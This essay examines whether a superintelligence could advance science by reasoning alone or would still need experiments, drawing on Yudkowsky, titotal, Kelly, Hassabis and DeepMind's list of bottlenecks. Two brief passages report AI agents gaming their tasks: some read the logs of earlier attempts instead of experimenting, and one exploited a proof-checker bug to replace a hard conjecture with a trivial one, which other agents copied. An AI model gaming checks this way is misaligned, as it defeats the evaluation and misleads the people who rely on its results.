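In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker, sending Earth about one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture-like grid. They study it for ten years before the next grid arrives. Eventually they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe and outwit the senders, who think far more slowly.

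Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. He accepts that learning from data has a limit, since each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. But that limit is remote, because 4,194,304 bits could in principle single out one of 2⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴ equally likely hypotheses.

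Observation plays a larger role in the story than in its moral. After ten years of thinking about the first grid, people still have two main theories, and the first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to rule out one of them. After the third grid, they have to make a major change to the physics they had built on the other.

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple claim step by step and found that the first steps hold up. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre move further than those near its edge, so a machine could infer a solid, three-dimensional object. With a third frame, it could compare how far the apple fell in each interval and discover acceleration. Further frames quickly become less informative, and the twenty-first shows almost nothing new.

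The step from "apples accelerate downwards" to "masses attract each other" fails. Two falling apples move side by side and do not visibly approach each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. To explain the apple's fall by attraction, the machine would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. A simpler explanation would be that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

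Getting from Newton to Einstein is harder still. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the frames = odds before × P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton).

Near the Earth's surface, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, or a few nanometres over a five-metre fall. That difference would not change a single pixel, so the last fraction is 1 and the frames don't change the odds. Astronomers told the theories apart by using telescopes to measure a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun during an eclipse.

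Part of Yudkowsky's claim holds if we read it literally. He said only that general relativity would be under consideration, and a mind that had explored all of geometry might well have it on a list. The accelerating spaceship is also close to the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein reach the theory. But then the hypothesis comes from mathematics and hardly at all from watching the apple. titotal's example pictures came from computer graphics programs that include neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, and a machine could not have known that from looking at them. titotal concludes that an AI could derive the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments, but would still need the experiments.

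### Kelly on "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, Kelly uses the title word to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that no mind could work out how the body ages just by reading the literature. Experiments on living things also take months or years, because researchers can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, but not to finish it overnight.

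Kelly criticizes a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins from online laboratories and two days later receives parts that assemble themselves into nanotechnology. The scenario already includes contact with the physical world, since laboratories supply the proteins by courier, but it assumes that everything works the first time. Kelly's argument is therefore strongest as a version of the speed claim, about how many experiments a discovery takes and how long each one lasts.

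A clever reader of the scientific literature can allow for publication bias but can't recover results that were never published. Codon's *AI for Science*, an essay from early 2023, describes a study of 221 social science survey experiments. Journals published 20% of the experiments that found no effect, compared with 62% of those with strong results. By one estimate, half of all clinical trials never have any results published.

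### A model that knows only what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of what reasoning can do with old data. As Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports, he would train an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would count it as AGI.

The test isolates reasoning well because Einstein had few relevant observations. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that there were too few for anyone to reach the theory by generalising from them. Einstein had to guess new premises and then deduce their consequences. Zahavy thinks a language model could make the deductions but not the guess, for which it would need a physically consistent model of the world, learned from more than text. If he is right, current models lack an understanding of ordinary physical experience rather than the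 results of further experiments.

Researchers have begun to attempt this with small models. Zhang Jiaxin describes two attempts in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI Achieve an 'Einstein-Style' Scientific Breakthrough?", 2026). In one, Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of the lift thought experiment and of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But its answers mostly imitated the style of old physics without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were related.

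Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text dated before 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some documents were misdated. Researchers can look for such leaks by comparing how well a model predicts text from before and after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that its model predicted earlier text better, needing 1.24 bits per byte compared with 1.60 for later text. The gap suggests that the model had not seen much of the later text, though differences in subject and style could also contribute to it.

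The paper lists models with cutoffs of 1900, 1913 and 1930, which have only about 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of what a leading model could do with the same knowledge. Developers can't easily build a much larger one, because far less text survives from before 1911 than people have written since.

Asking a modern model about old discoveries doesn't show whether it could have made them, because it may remember the answers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two rival explanations, such as relativity and Lorentz's ether, reinterpreted the facts. The model was right 87% of the time when the episodes had their real names, but only 48% when the researchers disguised them. Guessing would give 50%. Relativity was the exception. The model got it right every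 time, disguised or not, because its formula is recognisable under any names.

Researchers can also hide a law in data they generate themselves. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity. The model learned a different, incorrect law for each system. This was a failure of reasoning, and more observations of the same kind would probably not have helped, since one simple law already explained all the data the model had been given.

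The British research agency ARIA (2026) has AI agents discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds by experiment. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of running their own experiments.

### When existing data fit two theories

Even a perfect reasoner cannot tell which hypothesis is true when the evidence fits more than one. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that Hendrik Lorentz preserved the ether theory by proposing that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity also explained the result. The experiment could not show which explanation was right, although a reasoner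 might prefer Einstein's because it needs no undetectable substance.

Reasoning can still identify the observation that would decide between two theories. General relativity predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, while a calculation from Newton's theory gives about half that. Astronomers therefore knew to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse. Even careful analysis of a few nights of ordinary observations would not have settled the question.

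Theory does not always narrow the choice so much. *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, by a physician who blogs as chaotropy, reports that engineers needed about 3,200 full-scale tests to develop the Saturn V's main engine. About 2,000 of those were part of a programme to stop the flame from interacting destructively with sound waves in the combustion chamber. The engineers judged each new fuel injector layout by firing it, because nobody could then calculate the result well enough. Better simulations might have replaced many of the firings. Listgarten's warning that most sciences have far less data than protein folding suggests that many fields are in a similar position.

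### Chaos

In a chaotic system, a forecaster can know the laws perfectly and still fail, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow. If an error e doubles every T days, it reaches a size E that makes the forecast useless after

T × log₂(E / e)

days. Suppose errors double every two days. Measurements a thousand times finer then add 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days of forecast, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

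chaotropy estimated how much better reasoning and better measurement could each contribute, using film of a real double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. Equations fitted to the recordings followed its motion for a median of 0.91 seconds, and a small neural network managed 0.50. chaotropy then ran the equations from two starting points that differed by about as much as the camera's error. These runs stayed close for 1.40 seconds, which is therefore roughly the most that any forecaster could achieve with that camera. A perfect theory could add about half a second. A camera ten times sharper would add about a second, and one a hundred times sharper about two.

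Chaos limits prediction more than it limits action. A dragonfly can't foresee every turn its prey will make, but it catches about 95% of its targets by correcting its course 30 to 70 milliseconds after the prey swerves. A machine with sensors could similarly steer through events it couldn't have forecast. This is a good argument for the contact claim in tasks that need quick responses, since a sealed data centre couldn't make such corrections.

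### What people have not yet decided

Reed argues that some facts do not exist until people act. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no central planner could collect. Reed thinks a data centre has the same problem. Nobody yet knows whether customers will want a new product, because the customers themselves haven't made the choices that would reveal it. He compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and by the fifth minute the other players have made the plan worthless.

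Preferences are partly predictable. A supermarket can estimate next December's milk sales from last December's. Researchers are also building simulators in which AI agents play the members of a society, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level.

These predictions rely on records of what people chose before, so they still depend on earlier contact with the world. They are least reliable when a product is unlike anything people have bought, or when people respond to each other or to the prediction itself. A credible forecast that a bank will fail, for example, may cause its customers to withdraw their money.

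But learning from a market can be quick. If 30% of 1,000 randomly chosen customers buy a product in a trial, the share of all customers who would buy it is probably between 27% and 33%. Someone still has to run the trial, but it can be small, like the real-world tests of learning algorithms that Davidson proposes.

### A storm, a drug and a catalyst

Better computation has recently improved hurricane forecasts a lot, using observations that forecasters already had. Google DeepMind's model learned from records of past weather. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National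 Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days.

The limiting factor for that improvement was thought, specifically finding a better way to use old data, but the forecasts still need new measurements. As chaotropy notes, machine learning models of the weather start from the same fresh observations as conventional ones, and the European forecasting centre receives about 800 million observations a day. Without new observations, even the best model would soon do no better than a long-run average.

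The bottleneck for rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is now testing in patients, and more intelligence can't make their lungs respond sooner. Insilico dosed the first patient in the drug's Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

It might reduce the number of trials, however. Suppose one candidate drug in ten succeeds, so companies test ten on average for each approval. If better predictions raised the success rate to one in two, they would need to test only two. Each trial would take as long as before, but a company could bring five times as many drugs to patients on the same budget.

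Automated laboratories try to save time on both the thinking and the experiments. At the University of Liverpool, a mobile robot performed 688 experiments in eight days, while a program used the results of each batch to choose the next. The system found a mixture of chemicals that was six times as active as its starting mixture in using light to drive a reaction. Simulations could not fully capture such mixtures, so the speed of the search depended mainly on physical experiments. The system sped it up by working around the clock and choosing its experiments well.

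Robots can also run many experiments at once. Codon describes Lila, a system from a Californian company that created hundreds of thousands of microbial strains to overproduce 242 molecules. Automation may also make results more consistent. Two laboratories, in Boston and Berkeley, spent a year finding out why the same written procedure gave them different results. But automation doesn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for a tumour to grow or a patient to recover.

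### Google DeepMind's list of bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that might slow progress from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than large organisations of people. They include regulation, the cost of computing and the growing difficulty of research, and three others concern data and feedback.

The "data wall" is the point at which developers run out of good training data. Genewein and colleagues think that simulations, self-play and the improved outputs of earlier models may supply enough. If progress comes mainly from scaling up computation, they expect a shortage of data to slow it but not stop it.

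They are less confident about the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that a system trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form fundamentally new ones. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reach general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

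Only some of these gaps require data from experiments. A mathematician could invent calculus without new observations, but nobody could learn how electric currents affect magnets without trying it or reading about someone who had. The thought experiment therefore combines a lack of concepts with a lack of data, while Hassabis's test separates the two. There is also some evidence against the barrier in mathematics. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and according to Zhang Jiaxin, Mullainathan regards the result as a true conceptual advance that introduced new, small-scale abstractions. The result still combined ideas already in the literature.

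If superintelligence requires new concepts drawn from raw data, Genewein and colleagues expect an "Embodied Bottleneck". Despite the name, this is a form of the contact claim, since they require that someone test the new concepts against physical reality. An AI could propose laws at digital speed, but to confirm them it would have to wait for chemical reactions, moving masses and living organisms. Intelligence might then grow only as fast as experimental science. They add that millions of cooperating AIs might still far surpass people, even if no single AI got past the bottleneck.

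The "evaluation problem" is that developers have no reliable way to measure general ability beyond the human level. It would arise even without physical experiments. Automated checks can also contain mistakes. In one study, AI agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures when one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some tried to alert the organisers.

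Genewein and colleagues treat the size of each bottleneck as an open question. The bottleneck from physical experiments will vary enormously between fields. The Liverpool robot averaged one result every 17 minutes, while the first patient in the rentosertib trial may wait years to learn whether the drug works.
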